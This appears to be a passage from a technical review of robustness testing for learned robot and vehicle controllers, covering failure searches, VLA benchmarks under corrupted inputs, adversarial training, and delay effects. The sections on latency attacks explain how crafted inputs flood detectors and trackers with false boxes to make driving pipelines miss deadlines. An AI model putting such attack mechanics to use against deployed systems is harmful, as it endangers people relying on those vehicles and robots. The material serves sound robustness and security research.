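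A search that finds no failure proves much less than a verifier does. The taxiing search found none at δ = 0.027, but it started near the centre of the taxiway and tried only two disturbances. A search with another starting point or a better learner might have found one.

Most searches enforce realism by limiting the disturbances. AST limits them by likelihood, and Sohail and colleagues allow changes to less than 10% of the pixels. Neither limit ensures that a camera could produce the resulting image. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) instead searches over six scene parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. The simulator can render every resulting image, and the engineer can recreate the conditions. The search can't cover faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as a cracked lens.

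*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the image-generator approach described earlier to the same taxiing task. The training images came from a flight simulator, so the realism of the generated images still depends on that simulator.

### From simulator to machine

The most direct way to test whether simulated failures are realistic is to repeat them on a physical machine. Sohail and colleagues did this with 60 noise patterns, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track. They ran each pattern once on the physical rover and compared the result with two simulator runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

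| | Physical robot left the track | Physical robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulator showed a failure, the physical robot also failed 95% of the time. The robot failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so random predictions of failure would have been right 72% of the time. The robot also failed in 47% of the cases where the simulator showed a safe run, so a developer could use this simulator to choose patterns for physical tests, but not to rule patterns out.

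The physical track was U-shaped with tight turns, while the simulated one was a large oval with long straights, so some of the 28 missed failures may come from the harder track and not from errors in the simulated camera or motion. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the patterns worked on more than one layout, but this makes it impossible to measure the simulator's accuracy separately. Among the 27 patterns that caused failures in both settings, those that acted faster in the simulator also tended to act faster on the robot (correlation 0.62). All of this evidence is from one robot and one task.

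### Searches that vary timing

Few searches vary the timing or number of inputs, and none of those above varies timing and image content together. Nenchev's check includes delay, but fixes it at the worst case for each vehicle. The simulator in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing* (2025) can delay messages, repeat old values and add noise, but engineers set these faults by hand in a configuration file. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reports that harm became obvious once the average delay reached a tenth of the control interval, but it tested chosen delays rather than searching for the worst ones.

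The closest work concerns drone autopilots. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes tools that overload the autopilot's task scheduler or measure whether its tasks meet their deadlines. These tools detect updates that come too late but can miss small delays that gradually push the drone off course.

Searches over lost readings are rare, even though they have relatively few possible disturbances to cover. Each step involves one yes-or-no choice, compared with 128 pixel values per step in the taxiing study. A 20-step run of the one-variable plant therefore has about a million possible patterns of lost readings, and a computer can try them all.

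The simulator is a more likely obstacle. In the usual AST loop, it applies a disturbance and waits for the controller to act before moving to the next step, so a slow controller is never late. To search for input floods, an engineer would need to model how long the controller takes to process each scene and keep the plant moving during that time.

The engineer also has to check that the simulator applies the requested delay. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of robot arms, used camera delay settings of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of past images when the planner retrieved one, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds at all three settings.

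## Experiments with corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can choose a list of disturbances in advance, rather than search for failures, and compare how often the controller succeeds with and without each one. This shows how much ordinary faults lower the success rate, but only for the faults on the list. Much of the recent work tests VLA models on robot arms.

### Seven models and 22 disturbances

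In the LIBERO-MOR experiment, Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances to 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household jobs such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own joints and hand, three the commands sent to the motors, and two the objects in the scene. Each disturbance has a mild, a medium and a strong setting.

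Each model runs every combination of task, disturbance and setting five times, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs. Each disturbed run has a matching clean run with the same task and starting arrangement. With 200 clean runs per model, the seven models complete 93,800 runs in all. Only one disturbance is active at a time, and the test for success never changes.

The models succeeded in 79–97% of clean runs and 40–63% of disturbed ones. The table shows five of the seven models at selected settings. Each figure is a percentage of 200 runs.

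| Model | Clean | Light JPEG compression | Strong motion blur | 40% of the view covered | All joint readings missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 70.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 55.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 64.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 |

Covering part of the image did the most harm overall. Averaged over the three settings, which hide 10%, 20% and 40% of the view, the seven models retained a third of their success rate on clean inputs, and none retained more than 44%. Errors in the hand's measured position did the second most harm, with the models retaining 39% on average. Those errors had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 centimetres, along with 5 to 15 degrees of rotation.

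The models differed in how well they handled motion blur and missing joint readings. UniVLA succeeded in only 4% of runs with the mildest blur. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 got worse as blur increased, falling to almost zero at the strongest setting, while TBD-VLA did about equally well at all three blur strengths. But TBD-VLA failed nearly every run when zeros replaced all its joint readings, as did OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA. The other four models did about as well with all the readings missing as with a tenth of them missing. TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 have similar averages over all 22 disturbances (59.5% and 57.4%), but of the two, only GR00T-N1.7 would suit a robot with an unreliable joint sensor.

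A wrong reading can also reduce success more than a missing one. π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of runs with its joint readings missing and in 31% with the strongest noise on its hand position. For UniVLA, the figures were 55% and 11%. One explanation is that these models can work without the reading but still act on it when it looks plausible.

### A loss that hardly depends on the disturbance

Some of the drop in LIBERO-MOR is hard to attribute to the disturbances. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, but it lowered the scores of the five models in the table and AVA-VLA by between 22.5 and 34 points. π0.5 scored 74% with each of three mild disturbances: a slight change of brightness, a light shadow and faint image noise. Even more strangely, it succeeded more often when there were more extra objects on the table, in 75.5% of runs with one, 82% with three and 93% with five.

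Chen and colleagues note that small reversals between settings can be due to chance. With 200 runs per setting, chance can explain a difference of about 7 points, but not one of 17.5. The pattern suggests that something else about the disturbed runs lowers success by 20 points or more, but Chen and colleagues don't identify the cause.

The overall drop in LIBERO-MOR probably overstates the harm, as results from a similar benchmark also suggest. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the lighting in tasks based on the same 40, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. In LIBERO-MOR, what appears from its file name to be the same version fell from 92.5% to 68.5% with the mildest brightness change. The collapses to almost zero in LIBERO-MOR are more trustworthy, because a shared loss of 20 or 30 points could not produce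 them.

### Moved cameras and unfamiliar starting positions

LIBERO-Plus mostly tests unfamiliar inputs, such as the view from a camera in a new position, whereas LIBERO-MOR concentrates on corrupted ones. Fei and colleagues tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives percentage success rates for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all groups | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
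| None | 97.6 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 57.9 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.6 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.6 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 91.6 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background texture | 83.6 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Blur, fog and similar noise | 76.3 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 73.2 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to camera position and starting pose reduced performance the most across the ten models. Adding unrelated objects barely affected five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target object caused large drops. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually stands.

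UniVLA succeeded in 95.2% of undisturbed runs here and 79% in LIBERO-MOR, although both teams list the same published weights. LIBERO-MOR stops every run after 220 steps and uses ten-step command sequences for all models, which may not suit UniVLA. Success rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even without disturbances.

Fei and colleagues also applied disturbances in pairs, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each pair. Write s₀₀ for the success rate without a disturbance, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of the two, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when:

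s₁₁ ÷ s₀₀ < (s₁₀ ÷ s₀₀) × (s₀₁ ÷ s₀₀)

Measured retention under both disturbances was consistently lower than the product of the separate retentions. If a model retains 80% of its success under one disturbance and 70% under another, it would retain 56% under both if the effects were independent. A developer who multiplies results from single-disturbance tests, such as those in LIBERO-MOR, would therefore overestimate how well a robot would perform with both a moved camera and a dirty lens.

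### Ignored and distracting instructions

The two benchmarks seem to differ in how much changes to the instruction hurt performance. In LIBERO-Plus, rewriting the instruction was one of the milder changes, lowering success by an average of 25 points. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT succeeding in 0.5% of runs and AVA-VLA in 1.5%.

Fei and colleagues investigated why rewording instructions had so little effect. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on one group of tasks, picking up named groceries, stayed almost the same. When they changed the goal, for example by asking for the butter instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the model usually still picked up the original object. It had learned what to do in each scene and made little use of the words.

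An added clause wouldn't affect a model that ignored the text entirely, so this explanation doesn't account for the collapse in LIBERO-MOR. A network that ignores only an instruction's meaning can still be affected by its form, because the text passes through the same layers as the image, and an unusually long or oddly built instruction can disturb what those layers compute. Chen and colleagues suggest examining formatting, attention and gaps in the training data as possible causes. With a single added clause, two models failed almost completely, while the other five retained 60–73% of their clean success. This pattern fits a fault in how those two models process text better than a general difficulty with irrelevant information.

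The wording of the distraction also differs. One LIBERO-Plus example reads "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove". Such distractions are one of three kinds of rewriting, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all groups averaged 83.6% over the three. If the kinds had equal shares, it must have succeeded at least half the time with these distractions. The benchmarks' results agree for other changes of wording. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its clean success rate with each of paraphrases, vague instructions and typing errors, close to what it kept under the mildest image disturbances.

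### Comparing disturbances of different kinds

Researchers also disagree about which part of the loop is most fragile. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested π0 and two other models on LIBERO with 17 disturbances and found that errors in the commands did the most harm. In LIBERO-MOR, however, the models retained 61% of their success when the commands were wrong, late or missing, and only 54–56% when the images, instructions or joint readings were disturbed.

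Such rankings depend on how strong each disturbance is, and image blur and command noise can't be measured in a common unit. Even the same disturbance can give very different results. In a test by Guo and colleagues, noise of 0.1 on commands that range from −1 to 1 made π0 fail completely. When Chen and colleagues applied noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, π0.5 still succeeded in 68.5% of runs, 4.5 percentage points less than with a tenth of that noise. The two teams tested different models and may also have added the noise at different points. Noise of 0.1 changes the movement by a different amount depending on whether it is added before or after the robot's software converts the model's output into distances.

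Results for motion blur show a similar gap. π0 succeeded in 94% of runs with the blur that Guo and colleagues used, while π0.5 succeeded in 0.5% with the strongest blur in LIBERO-MOR. A claim that a model tolerates blur therefore means little unless it specifies how strong the blur was.

### Comparing outputs on a single image

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe ten physical robots that outside teams can operate over the internet. They report that changes of background and partial occlusion barely affect current VLA models. To demonstrate this, they took one input from a typical run, altered the images by hand, and plotted the models' outputs, which largely matched those for the unaltered input. They add that this agrees with their experience of running the robots.

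Matching outputs on one image are weak evidence that a whole task will go the same way. Suppose a robot's hand moves by the commanded distance at each step, and a covered patch of the image shifts every command 1 millimetre to the left. The output for the first image is the same whether or not the patch hides the hand. If the hand is still visible and the model corrects half of any offset at each step, the hand settles 2 millimetres from its target. If the patch hides the hand, the model makes no correction, and the hand is 10 centimetres off after 100 steps.

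The difference on one image may also be too small to notice. Guo and colleagues found that noise equal to 2.5% of the command range cut π0's success to 52%, and a shift of that size could be hard to see on a plot. The choice of image also matters, because an occlusion that is harmless while the arm crosses empty space may make the task fail if it occurs as the gripper closes.

A large change in output doesn't prove that the controller will fail, either. In the rover study described earlier, some noise patterns that altered the steering on recorded images caused no failure when the simulated rover drove. Single-image comparisons are a quick way to decide what to test next, but only complete runs show whether the task still succeeds.

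The claim could still be true of these robots, because each has at least two cameras. Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the one on the robot's wrist working. Three models still succeeded in 43–67% of runs, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black. An occlusion test should therefore state which cameras it covers. Yakefu and colleagues could do a stronger test by running their 30 tasks with and without a covered camera. Their best model succeeded 43% of the time with no deliberate disturbance, so a decline would be visible.

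### Physical robots

Physical tests avoid the artificial images of a simulator, but they allow far fewer runs. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three controllers on a robot arm that pushes a cup. One contains a simulated network of 136 neurons, copied from a roundworm and left unchanged during training. The other two are widely used designs. ACT outputs short sequences of actions, and diffusion policy forms each sequence by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

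Each controller ran 20 trials without a disturbance and 20 with each of four disturbances: noise added to the images, three lamps switched off, a green cloth as background, and displaced objects.

| Controller | No disturbance | Lamps off | Objects displaced | Range over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 18 | 15 | 15 | 15–16 |
| ACT | 16 | 8 | 9 | 8–14 |
| Diffusion policy | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0–12 |

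Diffusion policy clearly failed with the lamps off, but the smaller gaps between controllers are less certain. Two equally good controllers would show a difference as large as 15 successes against 9 in about one comparison in ten. The study also covers only one task with a fixed starting pose, and a person on site judged each trial.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the worm circuit with four standard networks and kept the rest of the controller the same. None of the replacements succeeded in more than 45% of trials under any disturbance. This is good evidence that the circuit helps, at least in this task. But it doesn't show that a standard controller trained on varied lighting would fail in the same way, because the team trained the comparison controllers using their original methods.

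Testers can bias the results of physical experiments without meaning to. Yakefu and colleagues asked three kinds of tester to run the same models on the same tasks. Developers of the models found positions from which the robot was more likely to succeed and kept placing objects there. Newcomers got unstable results because they didn't know how much the objects should vary. The team now overlays a reference image on the live camera picture and asks testers to move the objects until the two match. For direct comparisons, they propose that software choose the model at random after the tester has set up the scene, so that the tester doesn't know which model is running. Without such precautions, researchers who run 20 trials can mistake the effect of careful placement for robustness.

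Small vehicles are vulnerable to corrupted sensor readings too, as the racing-car and rover experiments described earlier showed.

### A controller for moving fluid

Corrupted readings also affect learned controllers outside robotics. *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (Gallagher and Guglielmi, 2026) controls a simulated fluid in a square box by moving the box's lid. The controller measures the fluid's velocity at 441 grid points, and one network compresses these measurements into 256 numbers. A second network predicts how those numbers will change for each of 512 possible lid movements. A simple formula, called a probe, calculates the fluid's kinetic energy from the predicted numbers, and the controller favours movements that bring the energy close to a target.

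With exact measurements, the controller kept the fluid's energy within 2.7% of the target on average. Noise of 5–15% of the typical velocity raised the error to 46–64%, and removing 5–25% of the grid points raised it to 60–85%. Even the mildest corruption made the controller less accurate than holding the lid at a constant reference speed, which uses no measurements and gave an error of 37.7%.

The first network's training included pictures with up to 90% of the grid points hidden, but the probe was fitted only to clean data. The paper concludes that corrupted measurements shifted the 256 numbers outside the range where the probe is accurate. Training one component for robustness therefore didn't protect the whole loop.

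### When a disturbance begins

Most of these tests hold the disturbance constant throughout a run. In LIBERO-Plus, the camera position, lighting, textures and instruction are set before the robot moves. Qian and colleagues treat the missing lamps and the green cloth as conditions for a whole trial. In the fluid experiment, the same grid points are missing throughout, but the noise changes at every step.

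Some tests use intermittent disturbances. LIBERO-MOR's milder settings for missing joint readings drop the readings at random, and Guo and colleagues include sudden spikes in the commands, which cut π0's success rate to 52%. But in their main results, neither team compares a fault that begins early in a run with the same fault beginning later.

The outcome of a fault can depend on when it begins. In the one-variable plant with a limited command, three lost readings do no lasting harm if they begin when x is 0.1, but they make failure unavoidable if they begin when x is 0.5. A robot that starts work in the dark may also move differently from one whose lamp fails as it lifts a cup. An experimenter could test for such differences by starting the same fault at several points in the task and recording how long the robot takes to recover. Chen and colleagues list recovery time among the measures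 they would like to add.

### Training with disturbances

Developers can include disturbances in the training data. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, partly because the training views were only 5 degrees away from the test views. Success with a changed starting pose for the robot, which the new data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

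Guo and colleagues choose the training disturbances automatically. Their method alters the recorded images or instruction but keeps the demonstrated action as the correct answer. At training step n, it picks the disturbance i with the highest score:

score = recent increase in training error + α × √(ln n ÷ nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is how often the method has used disturbance i, and α sets how much weight it gives to rarely used ones. Training therefore concentrates on the disturbances that are currently most harmful while still using the others. A second part of the method finds the small change to the demonstrated actions that raises the training error most, and trains the model on both the changed and the original actions.

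The table gives success rates in percent for three models: π0, π0 trained on randomly chosen disturbances, and RobustVLA, which the full method produces.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
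| Misleading instructions | 79.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Constant error in commands | 23.0 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| External force | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA did better than π0 on all 17 disturbances and almost as well on clean runs, but the gains were very uneven. Dead pixels went from a severe problem to a minor one, while performance under external force, which training did not include, improved by only 3.7 points. Together with the LIBERO-Plus result for starting poses, this suggests that such training mainly protects against the kinds of disturbance the developer included.

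Guo and colleagues trained π0 and RobustVLA on a physical arm with 25 demonstrations per task. Both models succeeded in every trial without disturbances. Under four kinds of disturbance, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. The team tried more demonstrations on one task, and the gap narrowed. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65% and RobustVLA reached 95%.

### Does adversarial training harm robots?

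Adversarial training applies the most harmful small change to each input instead of a random one. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued that this training makes robots worse at their ordinary work. They tested networks that steer a carrier robot using camera images or lidar. The networks with standard training drove best in the real world, although adversarial patterns could make them crash. Networks with proven protection against those patterns drove significantly worse, and how well they drove depended mainly on how strict the protection was.

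Lechner and colleagues' theorem concerns conditional errors, their term for errors confined to one part of the input space. Training must bring the worst error inside certain protected regions of that space below a threshold δ. If the network can't fit its ordinary training data to within δ, and does no better on new data than on training data, then its average error outside the protected regions is at least δ, and therefore at least as large as its average error inside them. The theorem compares two parts of the input space for one network, so it doesn't prove that the network drives worse than one with standard training. The evidence for that comes from the robot experiment.

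The random-choice column in the table above shows a similar pattern, though that training isn't adversarial. The training made π0 much better with dead pixels but 22.5 points worse with misleading instructions. A developer who tested only the disturbances on which π0 improved would have missed the decline.

RobustVLA is a counterexample to the broad claim. Its training includes worst-case changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, yet its clean success fell by only half a point. Two differences from the 2021 study may explain the small drop. Guo and colleagues started from a large model that had already learned from many robots. They also searched for harmful changes by following the network's gradients, which does not prove that they found the worst ones, while the networks in the 2021 study had to satisfy a proven bound. Adversarial training can therefore improve a robot controller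 with little loss of clean success, but it is still unclear whether a controller can have proven protection without driving worse.

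## Experiments with floods, delays and lost inputs

A controller can fail even when its readings are accurate, because its command comes too late or a reading never arrives. Some researchers measure how much an input can slow the computation, and others measure how much delay or loss the plant can tolerate. Few measure both on the same running machine, so readers often have to combine results from different systems.

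### Many messages or one costly input

In a conventional denial-of-service attack, someone sends so many messages that a network or server has no capacity left for ordinary ones. Legitimate traffic can have the same effect. People can be overloaded too, such as the staff who remotely help cars in a robotaxi fleet. Network engineers respond by limiting how many messages each sender can submit and adding capacity.

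A single input can also cause an overload if it takes far more computation than usual to process. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys deliberate cases, called latency attacks. These inputs are of ordinary size and arrive at the ordinary rate, so limits on the number of messages don't stop them.

Most of these attacks send far more items than normal to one stage inside the system. The items are false detections in a driving pipeline, or extra pieces of output in a model that generates its output piece by piece. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of that output, but some detectors have a processing step whose time grows with the square of the number of detections.

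The final output can stay correct during a slowdown, so a test that checks only accuracy can miss it. The slowdowns that most studies report are only lower limits on the worst case. An attack can also make a robot stop acting without adding any computation, so measuring computing time would not reveal it. Gu and colleagues treat this "denial of action" separately.

### Where false detections cost time

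A detector often marks the same pedestrian with several overlapping boxes. Many detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the most confident one, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. In the worst case it compares every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

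The time also depends on how the boxes are arranged. *Overload* (2023) timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes. If all the boxes are identical, the first pass deletes every duplicate, but NMS has to go through the whole list if no box can be deleted. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that the time grows quadratically once the number of boxes passes a threshold. In the version it analysed, a graphics processor (GPU) computes the overlaps and the main processor deletes the boxes, so the computer has to transfer data between the two for each candidate box.

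For each frame, the tracker then predicts where every known object should be, compares each prediction with every new box, and matches them up. The number of comparisons is the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes. Choosing the best overall match can take longer, because the usual algorithm's worst-case time grows with the cube of whichever count is larger.

False detections can accumulate in the tracker. It keeps a track for a while after the object disappears from view, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van is recognized as the same person on the other side. If ten new false tracks appear in every frame and the tracker keeps each one for 30 frames, it accumulates 300 false tracks, although the detector never reports more than ten false objects at once. A cap on the number of boxes per frame therefore limits the computation NMS needs but still allows a much larger number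 of tracks.

### Simulated crashes from slow tracking

Early latency attacks on driving systems mostly targeted NMS. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) also measured the effect of overloading the tracker, using four pipelines, two sets of recorded video and three graphics cards. On one card, their attack raised the latency of a pipeline with a simple tracker to 1,082 ms, while two earlier attacks on NMS raised it to 199 and 411 ms. The reported increases imply a normal latency of about 21 ms.

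Ma and colleagues then tested the consequences in a simulator running Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the Apollo car came to an intersection with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times for each pipeline. Under their attack, the Apollo car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the two earlier attacks and none at normal latency. The paper's introduction gives 70%, but the individual results average 95%.

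The researchers measured latency on recorded video, built a model of it, and inserted the resulting delay into the driving system, so the simulated car never processed the altered images. The crash rates therefore show how often Apollo crashes when its perception is about a second late, assuming an attacker can cause such a delay on a moving car.

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this gap by filming physical disturbances in two parking-lot scenes. When they ran the videos through three trackers, the average latency was 2.5 seconds, and tracking accounted for 99% of it. The trackers held about 1,900 tracks on average. NMS took about 2 ms, the same as on ordinary driving videos.

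The 97% failure rate in the simulators combines collisions and stop-sign violations. At speeds of 25 to 35 mph, the car hit another vehicle in 80–100% of the lane-change runs and drove past the stop sign in all the other runs. In the same test, the SlowTrack attack caused no collisions and two stop-sign violations in 60 runs.

SlowTrack's drop from 95% to almost nothing makes sense given how short its delays were. For this test, Ma and colleagues used the latencies of the fastest of their three trackers, which averaged about 0.94 seconds under SlowPerception and 0.19 seconds under SlowTrack. At 30 mph, a car travels 12.6 metres in 0.94 seconds and 2.6 metres in 0.19 seconds. A crash rate from one of these studies therefore applies only to a particular delay, speed and distance between vehicles.

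### Faster suppression and detectors that don't need it

A later paper, *Latency NMS Attacks* (NeurIPS 2025), introduced EVADE, a framework for checking whether published attacks on NMS work in realistic deployments, and found that they have very limited effects. Gu and colleagues explain that when NMS runs on a GPU, a serious delay requires more candidate boxes than the attacks can produce. This is consistent with the 2 ms that NMS took in the SlowPerception videos.

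The EVADE result doesn't rule out delays in the tracker. Some recent detectors avoid NMS by learning to output one box per object. They evaluate the same number of candidate boxes for every picture, so their computing time is constant. *TrackFlood* tested three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Detection time stayed within 1% of normal under every disturbance, but tracking time rose because the tracker ran on the main processor and received more boxes.

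In the milder test, each pixel changed by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Total latency with the ByteTrack tracker rose to between 1.09 and 1.47 times normal, depending on the detector, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. In a stress test with changes of up to 32 levels, the OC-SORT tracker took 13.54 times as long as normal and missed every deadline.

Part of the difference between 1.47 and 13.54 times normal latency comes from the change of tracker. For ByteTrack with the same detector, YOLOv10-n, the stronger disturbance raised latency from 1.47 to 6.90 times normal, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. This is still a severe failure, but the slowdown is about half the most quoted figure.

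A larger disturbance doesn't always cause more delay. When the maximum change rose from 16 levels to 32, the YOLO26-n detector's output rose only from 88 boxes per frame to 98, and latency with ByteTrack stayed at about 3.1 times normal. Over the same range, YOLOv10-n's output rose from 65 boxes to 238.

The slowest tracker can also have a small multiple. BoT-SORT spends a long, fixed time correcting for camera movement, so extra boxes increase its total time by only a small proportion. Yet at the 8-level limit with YOLOv10-n, 1% of its frames took longer than about 43 ms, the worst figure of any tracker at that limit. An engineer choosing a tracker for a car should compare milliseconds with the deadline and ignore the multiples.

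The timings in *TrackFlood* exclude preparing images and decoding the detector's output. Including this fixed work would lower the multiples but use part of the 33 ms, so the finding of no missed deadlines may be optimistic.

Random noise seems much less harmful than a disturbance designed to flood the detector with boxes. In a check of only six frames, the detector produced 7.3 to 7.7 boxes per frame under random pixel changes of up to 8 levels, compared with 7.5 on the original images and 10.5 under the designed disturbance. Real crowds and heavy snow need separate tests because they can fill a scene with boxes in ways that random pixel noise does not.

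### When one slow stage delays the whole system

A stage that becomes 43 times slower doesn't make the whole system 43 times slower. *TrackShield* (2026), a study of a defence for trackers, first measured a pipeline without the defence. Under attack, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. If all the other stages together take 20 ms, the total latency grows by this factor:

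(20 + 139.90) ÷ (20 + 3.27) = 6.9

The 20 ms is an assumption for this example. In the measured pipeline, the other stages took longer, so the overall factor was smaller. *TrackShield* reports a relative increase of 3.48 for the whole pipeline. If it defines this measure as SlowTrack does, the pipeline took about 4.5 times as long as normal, which fits a normal frame time of about 39 ms. Because the pipeline already took more than 33 ms per frame without an attack, the study counted a deadline as missed only when a frame took more than 50 ms.

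Small slowdowns may have no effect. With 20 ms of other work and a deadline of 33 ms, the tracker can take about 13 ms, four times its normal time, before any frame is late. A stage that runs in parallel with a slower one can slow down even more without making a frame late.

Queues can make a slowdown much worse. Suppose each frame takes 160 ms to process, as in the example, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. After one second, the computer has finished six frames and about 24 are waiting. If it processes them in order, the newest frame waits almost four seconds. When the flood ends and processing returns to 23 ms per frame, clearing the queue takes about two more seconds. If the computer instead discards waiting frames and always takes the newest, no queue forms, and commands are based on images only a few tenths of a second old.

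The system's response to a late result matters too. If a car's perception is late, slowing down may only inconvenience its passengers, while continuing with the old plan may make it hit something. Gu and colleagues list six factors that decide whether a slowdown becomes a failure: the slow stage's share of the total time, the slack before the deadline, existing limits, accumulation, shared resources and the response to late results. Most of the studies they survey measure only how much the model slows down.

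### Late actions on moving targets

A robot can miss a moving object because its camera image is out of date by the time it acts. In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three VLA models on four simulated tasks with moving targets. They added delays of 0 to 250 ms and ran each combination of conditions 200 times. The robot received 20 commands a second, so one control step lasted 50 ms.

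When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, a 100 ms delay cut the π0.5 model's success rate at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets were almost stationary, even a 200 ms delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points. Standard benchmarks with stationary objects therefore give little information about how much delay a robot can tolerate.

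The tasks differ partly in how much precision they need. The robot has to place the bowl within about 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. In another task, the robot drops a package into a basket with an opening 12.2 cm wide, so a 2 cm movement matters less.

Wen and colleagues measure observation staleness, the average time between taking an image and acting on it. Let L be the latency in control steps and H the number of actions the robot carries out before switching to a new sequence.

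In synchronous execution, the robot stops and waits for each new sequence. The first action comes L steps after the image and the last comes L + H − 1 steps after it, which gives:

synchronous staleness = L + (H − 1)/2

In continuous execution, the robot keeps moving on its old sequence while the model computes the next one. When the new sequence arrives, the robot skips the first L actions, because their time has passed, and carries out the next L. The ages of these actions run from L to 2L − 1 steps, so:

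continuous staleness = (3L − 1)/2

The table applies the formulas to sequences of five actions in synchronous execution.

| Latency | Synchronous staleness | Continuous staleness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (50 ms) | 3 steps (150 ms) | 1 step (50 ms) |
| 2 steps (100 ms) | 4 steps (200 ms) | 2.5 steps (125 ms) |
| 5 steps (250 ms) | 7 steps (350 ms) | 7 steps (350 ms) |
| 10 steps (500 ms) | 12 steps (600 ms) | 14.5 steps (725 ms) |

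Continuous execution uses fresher images when latency is below five steps and older ones when it is above. A robot that relies on it could therefore lose this advantage during an overload, when it most needs fresh images. The last row is calculated, not measured, because the experiments stopped at a latency of five steps. At a latency of ten steps, continuous execution would need sequences of 20 actions, but the tested models predict 10 or 16.

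A third method, lazy execution, separates the effect of old images from the effect of stopping. The robot requests a new sequence just early enough for it to arrive when the current one ends. The images are as old as in synchronous execution, but the robot never stops. In the basket task, with the target moving at 0.1 metres per second and a latency of 200 ms, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%, so most of the harm in that task came from the pauses.

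Fresher images helped with setting down the bowl. With a latency of 50 ms and a faster plate, continuous execution raised success from 51.5% to 70%. The benefit also depends on the model. The third model, GR00T N1.7, gained only 2 points from lazy execution in the basket task, where it succeeded only 52% of the time even with an almost stationary target and no delay.

### Predicting the effect of latency

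A delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues use this to predict success at latencies they haven't tested. They measure success at many target speeds without latency, then look up the success rate at a higher speed. The speed is multiplied by:

λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in staleness) + b × (pause steps ÷ action steps)

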